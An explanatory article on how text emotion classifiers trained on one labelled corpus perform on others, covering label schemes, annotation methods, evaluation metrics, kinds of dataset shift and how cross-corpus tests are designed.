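# Cross-corpus generalisation of text emotion classifiers

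## Emotion labels, text corpora and classifiers

A text emotion classifier is a program that assigns one or more emotion labels, such as anger, fear or joy, to a piece of writing. Researchers train it on a corpus, a collection of labelled texts, and usually test it on texts held back from that same corpus. They or others then use it on texts from elsewhere. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) gives the examples of following fear through a pandemic, comparing joy between communities and looking for sadness in clinical text. Researchers who study cross-corpus generalisation examine how well a classifier labels texts from outside the corpus it was trained on.

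Emotion classifiers often perform much worse on corpora they were not trained on. In *Towards a new Benchmark for Emotion Detection in NLP* (2024), Koufakou, Nieves and Peller trained a classifier on CARER, a corpus of tweets that Saravia, Liu and colleagues presented in *CARER* (2018). The classifier reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 score across six emotions) of 91% on tweets held back from training. A classifier trained on the same tweets scored in the mid-30s on comments from GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites for software developers. All three corpora use the same six labels.

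The fall from 91% to the mid-30s overstates the loss from changing corpora. The tweet classifier's 91% is an in-corpus score, measured on its source corpus, CARER, while the scores in the mid-30s are cross-corpus scores, measured on the target corpus of developers' comments. Classifiers that Koufakou and colleagues trained on the developers' comments reached only 44%. A classifier trained on the target corpus is called the native model, and it is a fairer baseline. The tweet classifier scores about ten points lower than the native model, keeping roughly four fifths of its score, a fraction known as the transfer ratio.

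The missing ten points could have several causes, which this experiment can't separate. Tweets and remarks about code share little vocabulary. Sadness is the second most frequent label in CARER, at 29% of the texts, while anger is second among the developers' texts. CARER's labels come from hashtags and those in the other two corpora from human readers, so "joy" may not cover the same texts in each. In the GitHub corpus, for example, "excellent, good luck!" is labelled joy and a very similar wish is labelled love. The classifier may also have learned phrases that go with a certain hashtag on Twitter but with no particular emotion elsewhere.

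### Label schemes

Most corpora use labels from a psychological theory of basic emotions. Paul Ekman's list has six: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik's has eight, in four opposing pairs: joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, anticipation and surprise. CARER and the developers' corpora follow Phillip Shaver and colleagues, whose list is the same as Ekman's but with love in place of disgust. Ekman's list is the most common. Bostan and Klinger (2018) surveyed fourteen corpora in *An Analysis of Annotated Corpora for Emotion Classification in Text* and found that nine used his six emotions, with small variations.

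Ekman's list has only one positive emotion, joy. Partly for this reason, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) drew up a longer list in *GoEmotions* for labelling Reddit comments. They started with categories from earlier psychological work and had raters try them on about 5,000 comments in two rounds. They dropped labels that raters seldom chose or could not agree on, such as boredom and calmness, and added others that kept coming up, such as disappointment and relief. The final list has 27 emotions plus a neutral label.

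GoEmotions also includes a label mapping from its emotions to Ekman's categories. Annoyance and disapproval go under anger, nervousness under fear, and grief, remorse, embarrassment and disappointment under sadness. Every positive emotion becomes joy, and every emotion classed as ambiguous, including curiosity and confusion, becomes surprise. Any comparison between corpora with different label schemes needs such a mapping. The same kind of model averaged an F1 of .46 on the 28 original labels and .64 on the grouped ones, so a coarser scheme can by itself raise a score by 18 points. Mapping also changes what a label covers, since a curious question now counts as surprise, though few people would call it "surprised". Even without mapping, what a label covers depends on the other labels in the scheme. As Öhman and Koufakou point out, GoEmotions has a nervousness label as well as a fear label,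 while Plutchik's scheme has no nervousness label.

Other corpora use numbers instead of categories. Valence measures how pleasant a feeling is and arousal measures how activated it is, so contentment is pleasant and calm, while rage is unpleasant and agitated. Fear is also unpleasant and agitated, so the two scales separate it poorly from rage. Appraisals, which record how a person evaluates an event, separate fear from rage better. They cover whether the event was pleasant, whether the person could control it, who was responsible and how certain the person was about it. Appraisal theories link anger to events that somebody else caused and fear to uncertainty. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (Klinger, 2026) includes all of these representations, bringing together 48 English and German corpora and testing models across them.

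Schemes also differ in how many labels a text may have. In a single-label corpus, every text has exactly one, and a model chooses the most likely. In a multi-label corpus, a text may have several or none, and the model makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each emotion. In practice, the difference affects only a minority of comments in GoEmotions, since 83% have one label. But anyone combining the two types of corpus must decide what to do with the rest. Koufakou and colleagues kept a GoEmotions comment only if all its labels fell into the same category of their shared scheme, which left 43,975 comments and presumably removed many of the emotionally mixed ones.

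### Where the labels come from

The oldest way to label emotion in text is to ask experts. For the Tales corpus, experts labelled 15,302 sentences from fairy tales by Beatrix Potter, Hans Christian Andersen and the brothers Grimm, and agreed unanimously on only 1,280. How later users handle disagreement matters a great deal. In their unified collection, Bostan and Klinger accepted a label in Tales only if all annotators had given it. For SSEC, a corpus of political tweets that experts also labelled, using Plutchik's eight emotions, they accepted a label if at least one annotator had given it. Under that rule, about 60% of the tweets count as expressing anger. Both choices followed the recommendations of the people who made each corpus.

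Crowd workers, recruited and paid through online platforms, are cheaper and more numerous. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) used them for the English part of its 28-language collection. Between 5 and 30 people rated each text, giving every emotion an intensity from 0 to 3. An emotion counts as present if at least two people gave it 1 or more and the average rating is above 0.5. If three of ten raters give fear a 2 and the other seven give it 0, the average is 0.6, and the text is labelled as fearful although most raters saw no fear in it. GoEmotions used three raters per comment, and added two more where the first three shared no label. For training and testing, it dropped any label that only one rater had chosen. In *XED* (Öhman, Pàmies and colleagues, 2020), the annotators, mostly university students, labelled single lines from film subtitles without seeing the lines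 around them.

All these annotators are guessing at somebody else's state of mind. Self-reports avoid the guess because writers describe their own emotions. For ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, researchers named an emotion and asked people in 37 countries to describe an occasion on which they had felt it. Because the label comes before the text, the researchers fix the prevalence of each label, meaning the share of texts that carry it. ISEAR has close to 1,095 texts for each of its seven emotions, a balance that no sample of ordinary writing would show. The writer's report also determines the label, even where a reader of the same few lines would have chosen a different one.

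Distant supervision uses no annotators and takes the label from a signal already in the data. The Twitter Emotion Corpus (TEC) consists of tweets whose writers had added one of six hashtags, such as #anger or #fear. CARER uses a wider set of hashtags, in which #depressed and #grief both stand for sadness. The method yields very large corpora at almost no cost, but their label distributions reflect how people use hashtags. In TEC, 39% of the tweets are labelled joy, under 4% disgust and about 7% anger. In SSEC, which also comes from Twitter, 60% are labelled anger.

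| Corpus | Texts | Size | Labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | descriptions of emotional events | 7,665 | joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame, guilt; single | self-reports for a given emotion |
| Tales | sentences from fairy tales | 15,302 (1,280 unanimous) | Ekman's six, with anger and disgust merged; single | experts |
| TEC | tweets | 21,051 | Ekman's six; single | hashtags |
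| SSEC | political tweets | 4,868 | Plutchik's eight; multiple | experts |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 58,009 | 27 emotions and neutral; multiple | crowd workers |
| XED (English) | film subtitles | 17,520, plus 6,420 neutral | Plutchik's eight and neutral; multiple | mostly students |
| BRIGHTER (English) | social media posts | 5,651 | anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise; multiple | crowd workers |
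| CARER | tweets | about 417,000 | anger, fear, joy, love, sadness, surprise; single | hashtags |

Corpora can also differ in perspective. The label may describe the emotion of the writer, the reader or a person in the text. A headline about a flood may describe desperate residents but leave the reader only sad. ISEAR records what the writer felt. GoEmotions and BRIGHTER record what other people think the writer or speaker felt, and the students who labelled XED were told to take the speaker's point of view.

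How a corpus is labelled partly explains CARER's 91%. Klinger trained the same model on each of dozens of corpora. In-corpus scores were highest where the labels follow from the text by construction or from hashtags, or where annotators had agreed strongly, including on CARER (.91) and Tales (.81). The model scored .75 to .76 on ISEAR and a similar corpus of self-reports, and about .40 on two corpora of dialogue. A high in-corpus score may therefore reflect an easy corpus rather than a good classifier.

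### Three kinds of model

The simplest classifiers in this literature start from a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs in a text. Training gives every word a weight for every emotion, and the classifier adds up the weights and converts the sums into probabilities. This is logistic regression, which older papers call a maximum entropy classifier. It ignores word order, so it treats "I won, so he lost" and "he won, so I lost" as the same text. It also ignores any word missing from the training corpus, which is a handicap on a new kind of text. Bostan and Klinger used this model throughout, reasoning that it was simple, easy to reproduce and, by the results then available, nearly as good as neural networks.

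Since about 2019, most studies have fine-tuned an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its content. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa first learn to predict hidden words in huge quantities of unlabelled text, a stage called pre-training. The researcher then adds a small output layer with one unit per emotion and continues training on the emotion corpus, usually for only a few passes. Because of the pre-training, a word that never occurs in the emotion corpus can still have a useful representation, close to those of words that do. Koufakou and colleagues trained a smaller relative of RoBERTa on CARER, with 82 million parameters compared with about 125 million in RoBERTa's basic version. Klinger used DeBERTa for English and XLM-R, a multilingual RoBERTa, for English and German.

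A large language model can classify emotions without being trained on emotion corpora. The researcher writes a prompt containing the text and the permitted labels, and the model generates an answer. Klinger gave no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), while Muhammad and colleagues gave eight (few-shot) and asked the model to reason step by step before answering. A zero-shot model has no source corpus in the usual sense, so only the wording of the prompt, if anything, conveys what the annotators of a particular corpus meant by "surprise".

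### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Suppose a single-label classifier has sorted 1,000 comments into joy, anger and fear. Fear is rare, with 20 comments. In this confusion table, rows give the true labels and columns give the labels the classifier assigned. The numbers are invented.

| | Predicted joy | Predicted anger | Predicted fear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly joy | 540 | 58 | 2 | 600 |
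| Truly anger | 70 | 306 | 4 | 380 |
| Truly fear | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 614 | 370 | 16 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of a classifier's positive decisions that are right. It predicted fear 16 times and was right 10 times, so its precision for fear is 10/16, or .625. Recall is the share of the true cases that it found, here 10 of 20, or .50. A classifier can push up either at the expense of the other, by predicting fear very sparingly or very freely, and F1 combines the two so that neither extreme pays:

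F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For fear this gives .56. The same sums give .89 for joy and .82 for anger.

There are two common ways to combine three such figures into one. Macro-F1 is their plain average, (.89 + .82 + .56) / 3, or .75, in which 20 fearful comments count as much as 600 joyful ones. Micro-F1 pools the right and wrong decisions for all labels and applies the formula once. When every text has exactly one true and one predicted label, micro-F1 is the share of texts the classifier got right, here 856 of 1,000, or .86.

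Suppose the classifier now stops predicting fear and labels those 16 comments angry instead. It gets the 10 fearful comments wrong and the 4 angry ones right, so 850 comments are correct and micro-F1 falls from .86 to .85. But the F1 for fear is now zero, and macro-F1 falls from .75 to .57. In a real example, the model that Demszky and colleagues trained on GoEmotions scored zero on grief, which is about one thirtieth as frequent as admiration in that corpus. Leaving grief out of the average would raise their macro-F1 from .46 to .48, and the effect of one such failure would be several times larger with six labels instead of 28. Most cross-corpus studies report macro-F1, but Bostan and Klinger report micro-F1, so their figures are not directly comparable with later ones.

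F1 is calculated from a classifier's decisions, which in a multi-label classifier depend on a threshold, the predicted probability above which the classifier assigns the label. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, so .5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two fearful texts have predicted probabilities of .30 and .10, and three other texts have .20, .05 and .02. The fearful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fearful and a non-fearful text, so the AUROC is .83. F1 changes with the threshold even though the ranking stays the same. With a threshold of .5, the classifier labels no text as fearful and F1 is zero. With a threshold of .08, it labels both fearful texts and one other text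 as fearful, and F1 is .80.

AUROC and F1 can give very different impressions of how well a classifier transfers to another corpus. Öhman and Koufakou trained one RoBERTa model on BRIGHTER and another on GoEmotions, and tested both on GoEmotions. Averaged over five emotions, the BRIGHTER model had an AUROC of .855, against .950 for the GoEmotions model. Its F1, with thresholds carried over from BRIGHTER, was .115, against .569. The BRIGHTER model therefore kept 90% of the GoEmotions model's AUROC but only 20% of its F1. The 90% overstates how well the model transferred, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of .5. Counting only the AUROC above .5, the figure is 79%.

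## What can differ between two corpora, and what each difference does to a score

A corpus is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), where x is a text and y is its label. When a classifier does worse on a target corpus than on its source, some part of this distribution has usually changed. There are two ways to factor it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y)

Both factorisations are always mathematically valid. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, choose between them according to how the data arose. P(x) P(y | x) suits data where the text came first and was then labelled, as when a GoEmotions rater reads a Reddit comment, while P(y) P(x | y) suits data where the label came first, as in ISEAR.

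Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a model trained on film subtitles might be tested on political tweets, which contain many words that are rare in its training data, even though the annotators of both corpora would give any one text the same label. A classifier that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would still be the best one available, and its score would fall only if the tweets were harder for any classifier to label. Real classifiers learn P(y | x) well only for the kinds of text they were trained on, and they have to extrapolate to other kinds.

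Under prior shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. If the ISEAR researchers had asked for fear five times as often as for joy, there would have been more descriptions of fear, but they would have looked the same as they do now. Much of the literature calls this "label shift" or "target shift". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists both among many synonyms. "Label shift" is an unfortunate name here because the meaning of the label has not changed.

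Prior shift alone changes F1 but not AUROC, because AUROC compares texts that have the label with texts that don't, regardless of how many there are of each. For example, a classifier might find 80% of fearful texts and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If half the texts are fearful, its precision is .94 and its F1 is .86. If only 2% are fearful, its precision falls to .25 and its F1 to .38, because false positives now outnumber true positives.

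Under concept shift, the same text would get different labels in the two corpora. One team of annotators might label "a bit nervous about tomorrow" as fear, while another uses a separate label for nervousness. If the teams differ only in how strong a feeling must be to get a label, a classifier trained on one corpus may still rank the other's texts well and score worse only on its yes-or-no decisions. If they mean different things by "surprise", the ranking gets worse too, and changing the threshold won't fix it.

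González and colleagues point out that prior shift can change P(y | x), so a change in P(y | x) is not enough to establish concept shift. Suppose "oh my God" is equally common in fearful texts and in all others. The phrase is then no evidence of fear, and the probability that a text containing it is fearful equals the prevalence of fear, say 2% in one corpus and 50% in another. P(y | x) differs even though both corpora define fear the same way. This happens only with ambiguous texts. If the emotion in every text were clear, a change in prevalence would alter P(x) but not P(y | x), and would meet the usual definitions of both prior shift and covariate shift.

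Not every change in prevalence is a prior shift. During a pandemic, fearful posts become more frequent, but the additional ones are mostly about illness, so P(x | fear) changes along with P(fear). Changing the annotation rule can also change prevalence, even when the texts stay the same. If SSEC required unanimity instead of one annotator's vote, presumably far fewer of its tweets would count as angry. That would be concept shift, but it would look the same as prior shift in a table of label frequencies.

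Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change at once because they considered them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases are probably the norm between emotion corpora, including between CARER and the developers' comments.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Prior shift is the one kind of shift with an exact correction. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text x is fearful are

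P(fear | x) / P(not fear | x) = [P(x | fear) / P(x | not fear)] × [P(fear) / P(not fear)]

The first bracket is the evidence in the text, and under prior shift it is the same in both corpora. Only the second bracket changes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that the evidence drops out when one corpus is subtracted from the other. Writing π for the prevalence of fear gives

target log-odds = source log-odds + log[π_target / (1 − π_target)] − log[π_source / (1 − π_source)]

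Every text's log-odds move by the same amount, whatever the text contains.

Suppose that fear makes up 2% of the source and 50% of the target, and that the source model gives a text a probability of .20. The source log-odds are log(.20/.80), or −1.39. The prior log-odds are −3.89 in the source and 0 in the target, so the correction adds 3.89. The corrected log-odds are 2.51, a probability of about .92. A score of .20 reflects strong evidence of fear when only 2% of texts are fearful, and the same evidence makes fear very likely when half the texts are fearful.

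The correction doesn't change the order of the texts, so the AUROC for fear stays the same, but it does change the decisions. In this example, a corrected probability of .5 corresponds to an uncorrected score of .02. Anyone who kept the usual threshold of .5 on the uncorrected scores would reject every text between .02 and .5, although each is more likely than not to be fearful. Conversely, a model trained on the 50% corpus and applied to the 2% corpus would label far too many texts as fearful.

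*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the general form of the correction for single-label corpora with several emotions. Each label's probability is multiplied by its target prevalence divided by its source prevalence, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If the target prevalences are unknown, an iterative procedure estimates them. It starts with the source prevalences, corrects the probabilities for every target text, averages the corrected probabilities to get new prevalences, and repeats until the prevalences settle. Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the uncorrected network was right 90.1% of the time. Correcting with the true prevalence raised this to 94.0%, and correcting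 with the estimated prevalence raised it to 93.6%, even though the average estimate was 14.7% instead of 10%.

The method assumes that P(x | y) is the same in both corpora. The artificial data were designed to meet this assumption, but two emotion corpora rarely will. The correction also needs accurate source probabilities, because it moves a badly calibrated score by the same amount as a good one. Even when the correction works, that doesn't prove prior shift was the cause. Öhman and Koufakou found that a shift computed from training prevalences halved the excess probability error of transferred emotion classifiers, but they warn that a constant difference in log-odds is consistent with prior shift without establishing it. Stricter annotators could produce much the same pattern.

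### A bound on the target error

There is no comparable formula for covariate or concept shift, but there is a limit to the damage. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for a yes-or-no label and any classifier h,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Error here is the share of wrong decisions, so the bound applies to accuracy and does not carry over directly to F1. A further term covers the uncertainty in estimating d from a limited number of texts, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

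Two classifiers of the type in use, say two logistic regressions, may disagree with each other at different rates on source texts and on target texts. The distance d between the two collections of texts is twice the largest difference between these rates that any such pair can produce. Its definition doesn't require labels.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve, and h\* is the classifier that achieves it. On the target corpus, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on target texts than on source texts, and on source texts they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus the source and target errors of h\*, which sum to λ.

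Ben-David and colleagues illustrated the theory with classifiers that labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They estimated the distance between two product types by training another classifier to tell their reviews apart; the better it did, the greater the estimated distance. When the target was clothing reviews, classifiers trained on more distant sources made more errors. But the bound was of little use as a guarantee. For book and DVD reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed an error rate worse than coin-tossing, though the actual error could be much lower.

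They treated λ as negligible for these reviews, which was reasonable because a classifier that gives positive weight to positive words and negative weight to negative ones should work for both books and deep fryers. This assumption is much less safe for emotion labels. Suppose two teams label the same 1,000 texts for fear and disagree on 300 of them. A classifier gives one answer per text, so on each of those 300 it is wrong by one team's labels. Any classifier's two error rates therefore add up to at least .30, so λ is at least .30, even though the distance d is zero because the texts are identical.

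Many methods of domain adaptation try to reduce d. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains an encoder to represent texts or images so that a second classifier cannot distinguish source from target. This cannot help with the two teams above, because there is no distance to remove and their disagreement about 300 texts remains. It can also do harm. If the representations of source and target texts have the same distribution, a classifier will predict fear equally often in both corpora. A classifier that is perfect on a source with 2% fear will predict fear for 2% of a target in which half the texts are fearful, so it must misclassify at least 48% of the target texts. Alignment can also raise λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding from image classification that the best joint error was much higher on DANN's features than on those of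 an ordinary pre-trained network.

It would be useful to measure λ before trying any of this, but that requires labelled target texts. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source classifier.

### Cues that hold in only one corpus

A classifier can also fail on texts whose labels nobody disputes. Suppose 100 source texts mention an exam and 90 of them are fearful, mostly because the writers are dreading it. In the target, 100 texts mention an exam but only 20 are fearful, because most of the writers have just passed. The two annotation teams would agree on the label of every text. A classifier that has learned to predict fear from the word "exam" is right on 90% of these source texts and 20% of these target texts. Testing it on held-out source texts would not reveal the problem, because "exam" usually signals fear there too.

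By the definitions above this is covariate shift, since the same text would get the same label in both corpora. But for a classifier that relies on the single word "exam", it behaves like concept shift, because the probability of fear given that word has fallen from .90 to .20. The right name depends on whether x stands for the whole text or for the features the model uses. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, allow either. They suggest that when a change in the relation between features and labels causes a large drop in performance, the features may not be suitable for predicting in both corpora.

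The bound accounts for the example exactly. If some classifier that uses the whole sentence labels all 200 texts correctly, λ is zero. That classifier and the exam classifier disagree on 10% of the source texts and 80% of the target texts, so ½d is at least .70. Adding the exam classifier's source error of .10 to that .70 gives .80, which is its target error. A classifier that works on both corpora therefore exists, but the source corpus offers little reason to prefer it, since the two classifiers differ on only 10 of its 100 texts. Topic words like "exam" are obvious candidates for cues that work in one corpus and fail in another, but a hashtag habit or a stock phrase could have the same effect.

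A score can also drop when x leaves out a variable that helps predict the label and differs between the corpora. Cai and colleagues used census data without education to train a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job. The model was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland, where people are better educated. Adding education raised the Maryland figure to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. In an emotion corpus, the missing variable might be the event behind a self-report, or the lines before and after a subtitle.

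### The same drop from different causes

Part of a drop in score may only reflect a harder target corpus, as it probably did when the CARER classifier was tested on developers' comments. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) defines the source drop as the model's in-corpus score minus its score on the target corpus, and the target drop as the score of a model trained on the target corpus minus that same cross-corpus score. The two drops have the same average over all ordered pairs in a set of corpora.

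Even the target drop doesn't show what caused it. Consider two invented pairs of corpora, each with a classifier that decides whether a text expresses fear. In pair A, both corpora contain the same kinds of text in the same proportions, but the source annotators count mild worry as fear and the target annotators don't. In pair B, all the annotators agree on what counts as fear, but the target contains far more irony than the source.

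| Pair | Kind of text | Share of source | Correct in source | Share of target | Correct in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mild worry | 20% | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| A | everything else | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| B | ironic | 20% | 70% | 84% | 70% |
| B | literal | 80% | 95% | 16% | 95% |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 74% in both pairs, although pair A is pure concept shift and pair B is pure covariate shift. If the native models reach 90% on both targets, the target drops and transfer ratios are also identical. Prior shift could produce the same scores, since replacing "ironic" with "fearful" and "literal" with "not fearful" in pair B doesn't change the arithmetic.

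Adding ironic texts to the training data would help in pair B but not in pair A, where the classifier already follows the source annotators' labelling. To tell the two pairs apart, the source annotators could relabel the target texts. Accuracy would then return to 90% in pair A and stay at 74% in pair B.

Without relabelling, the causes have to be estimated. The method of Cai and colleagues compares the corpora on texts that could plausibly have come from either. It trains a classifier to tell source from target, and gives most weight to the texts that this classifier cannot place with confidence. The rise in error from source to target then has three parts:

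1. the rise from all source texts to the shared texts, both with source labels, which is large if the target has more of the texts that were already hard in the source;
2. the rise on the shared texts when target labels replace source labels;
3. the rise from the shared texts to all target texts, both with target labels, which is large if the model does badly on texts that were rare or absent in training.

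Cai and colleagues' census experiments show why the split is useful. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right for 66% of the general population, and one whose training data merely had too many young people was right for 69%. The scores are close, but the first model lost accuracy mainly on people unlike any in its training data, and it needed new data on older people to reach 73%. For the second model, giving more weight to the older people already in the training data was enough to reach 80%. Cai and colleagues also examined DANN on satellite images. Compared with ordinary training, it lost less accuracy to changed features but more to a changed relation between features and labels, and did no better overall.

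The method can also measure prior shift by splitting a drop by label instead of by text. The two splits are alternative ways to explain the same drop, and their parts can't be added together, because a change in label prevalence normally changes the mix of texts too. A statement such as "40% of the loss is due to prevalence" therefore makes sense only for a particular split.

An average score can also hide failures on a small group of comments. If two teams of annotators differ only over sarcastic thanks, the overall score may barely change even though the classifier fails on nearly all such comments. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) makes the same division between changed inputs and changed labels, but looks for subgroups in which either one causes a large drop in performance. The analyst has to decide beforehand the smallest group and the smallest drop that matter.

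All such estimates are a problem when the corpora share few texts, because the data can't show how the annotators of a fairy-tale corpus, for example, would have labelled remarks about a software bug. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift, the average difference between the two labellings of the same input, is then undefined because it can take any value, depending on what one assumes about the labels nobody collected. They instead match source inputs to target inputs to keep the total distance between matched inputs small. The average distance, plus a term that keeps the matching from being too rigid, measures covariate shift, and the average difference between the labels of matched inputs measures concept shift. Both can be estimated from samples, and together they give a new bound on the target error.

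Chen and Xia tested this method on enzymes and images. For emotion corpora, the result would depend heavily on how distance is measured. Where two corpora hardly overlap, the method may match a fairy-tale sentence labelled fear with a bug report labelled anger. It would count the different labels as concept shift, even if the texts really do express different emotions and the two sets of annotators would have agreed on both labels.

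## How a cross-corpus test is set up

To run a cross-corpus test, the researcher chooses the corpora, maps their labels onto each other, splits the data, removes duplicate texts, trains the classifiers, sets thresholds, computes a score and compares it with a reference score. Some of these decisions can change the score as much as a real difference between the corpora would.

### Pairwise grids and leaving one corpus out

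In a pairwise grid, the researcher trains one model on each corpus and tests every model on every corpus. Twelve of the fourteen corpora that Bostan and Klinger surveyed have emotion categories, so their grid has 144 cells, with 12 in-corpus scores and 132 cross-corpus scores. For the cross-corpus scores, they trained on all of one corpus and tested on all of another. Klinger instead tests only on the target corpus's held-out test texts, so that models trained on other corpora label the same texts as the model trained on the target.

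A grid shows which sources suit which targets, but each score depends on the source corpus's size as well as its content. CARER has over fifty times as many texts as ISEAR, and a model trained on CARER might transfer better for that reason alone. The benchmark in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* avoids this by giving every domain within a task the same amount of training data, such as 10,000 reviews for each of six kinds of product or service. Emotion researchers mostly use each corpus at its original size.

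A grid also gives several scores for each target, one per source. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) reduced ten social-media datasets to four emotions and averaged each target's scores over all nine sources, with three training runs per source. Reporting only the best of the nine would overstate what a user can expect, because a user without target labels doesn't know which source is best.

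The main alternative is to pool all the corpora except one, train a single model on the pool and test it on the corpus left out. Bostan and Klinger added a column for this test to their grid. It is closer to the situation of someone who has many labelled corpora and new texts from another source. But it doesn't show which corpora in the pool helped, and the largest can dominate. In *The SuperEmotion Dataset* (Junqué de Fortuny, 2025), which pools five corpora, CARER supplies 78% of the training texts. Pooling also requires one label set for all the corpora, whereas a grid needs only a shared label set for each pair.

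Some pooled experiments include the target corpus in training. Koufakou and colleagues pooled eleven corpora, including training texts from every corpus they tested on, so their scores are in-corpus scores with extra training data. Leaving the target out can lower the score considerably. Klinger's pooled model reached 89% of the native model's score on a corpus in its pool, but only 69% when trained without that corpus.

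### Mapping the labels

Researchers disagree about what a label mapping should contain. Four published mappings treat even some common labels differently:

| Original label | Bostan and Klinger | Koufakou and colleagues | Junqué de Fortuny | Klinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shame | sadness | anger | not in these corpora | shame/guilt |
| guilt | sadness | sadness | not in these corpora | shame/guilt |
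| disgust | disgust | disgust | anger | disgust |
| love | love | love | love | outside the shared set |
| trust | trust | trust | love | trust |

How a mapping handles shame and guilt greatly changes the emotion proportions in ISEAR, where seven emotions are equally frequent. Bostan and Klinger's mapping counts both as sadness, which triples the number of sad texts to 3,285, or 43% of the corpus. Koufakou and colleagues' mapping would make anger and sadness 29% each. Klinger's would leave anger and sadness at 14% each and put shame and guilt, another 29%, in a separate class. The mapping alone can therefore make ISEAR seem to differ from another corpus in how common each emotion is.

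No way of handling shame and guilt is clearly right. Keeping them separate preserves what the writers reported, but few corpora have either label, so most pairs of corpora can't be compared on them. Merging them with sadness or anger lets more corpora be compared but makes the category vaguer.

Mapping can create a label that no annotator used. CrowdFlower, a corpus of tweets with 13 labels, has no label for disgust, but Bostan and Klinger's version has 179 tweets labelled disgust because they mapped boredom to it. Junqué de Fortuny counts boredom as neutral. Bostan and Klinger also counted CrowdFlower's "hate" label as anger, which raised the number of tweets labelled anger from 110 to 1,421.

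A mapping also involves a guess about how annotators labelled texts that fit a label they didn't have. Suppose the source has a shame label and the target doesn't. The target's annotators gave texts about shame some other label. Mapping shame to anger works for this pair only if they chose anger. If they chose sadness, the mapping itself introduces a concept shift.

Even a single study can map the same label differently for different corpora. For GoEmotions, a corpus of Reddit comments, Piccolo and colleagues used the official mapping, which counts love as joy. For EMit, a corpus of tweets, they chose not to map love to joy and kept only texts with one of their four labels, which excluded tweets labelled only with love.

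Researchers can reduce the effect of mismatched labels by scoring each pair of corpora only on the labels that both have. Öhman and Koufakou do this strictly. They compare five emotions that have the same name in all three of their corpora and merge only obvious synonyms, such as happiness and joy, so GoEmotions' nervousness stays separate from fear. The drawback of scoring by pair is that the set of shared labels varies. *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (2026) uses eleven labels, nine of which also occur in GoEmotions but only seven in SemEval-2018, a corpus of tweets. An average over nine emotions is not comparable with an average over seven, especially if the two extra ones are hard to classify. Klinger suggests either fixing the set in advance (by default anger, fear, joy and sadness) or dividing each score by the native model's score on the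 same emotions.

Merging all labels into a common set means the scores cover the same categories wherever the corpora have them. Sometimes these categories share only a name, as with "sadness" in ISEAR.

Under either method, some texts have no label in the shared set. Bostan and Klinger kept them all. A single-label classifier that has no label for disgust must then give a text that expresses disgust some other label, which presumably counts as an error. Piccolo and colleagues removed such texts, including neutral ones. This makes the choice between the four emotions fair, but the test is easier than real use, where many texts express none of them.

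### Missing labels and multiple labels

A corpus without a disgust label can still contain disgusted texts. Suppose corpus A has 100 texts labelled as disgusted, and corpus B has 300 texts that express disgust but no label for it. Pooling the two and filling the gaps with zeros creates 300 false negatives, so only 100 of the 400 disgusted texts have the label. A well-calibrated model that can't tell the corpora apart would give disgusted texts a probability of .25 and, with a threshold of .5, would never predict disgust. A model that can tell them apart may instead learn a dataset-specific cue, namely that texts resembling corpus B are never disgusted.

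The remedy is masking. In training, the loss for a text is a sum of penalties, one for each emotion, and masking multiplies each penalty by 1 if the corpus annotates that emotion and by 0 if it doesn't:

loss = Σ mask(emotion) × penalty(label, predicted probability)

The model then learns about disgust only from corpus A. Öhman and Koufakou and Klinger both train their models on several corpora in this way. The data must distinguish "absent" from "not annotated", as Bostan and Klinger's file format does. For example, its record for an SSEC tweet quoting the Gospel of Matthew on humility has a 1 for joy, anger, disgust and trust, a 0 for sadness and fear, and an empty value for love and confusion, which SSEC's annotators could not choose. Likewise, in testing, a prediction of disgust is neither right nor wrong if the target corpus has no disgust label.

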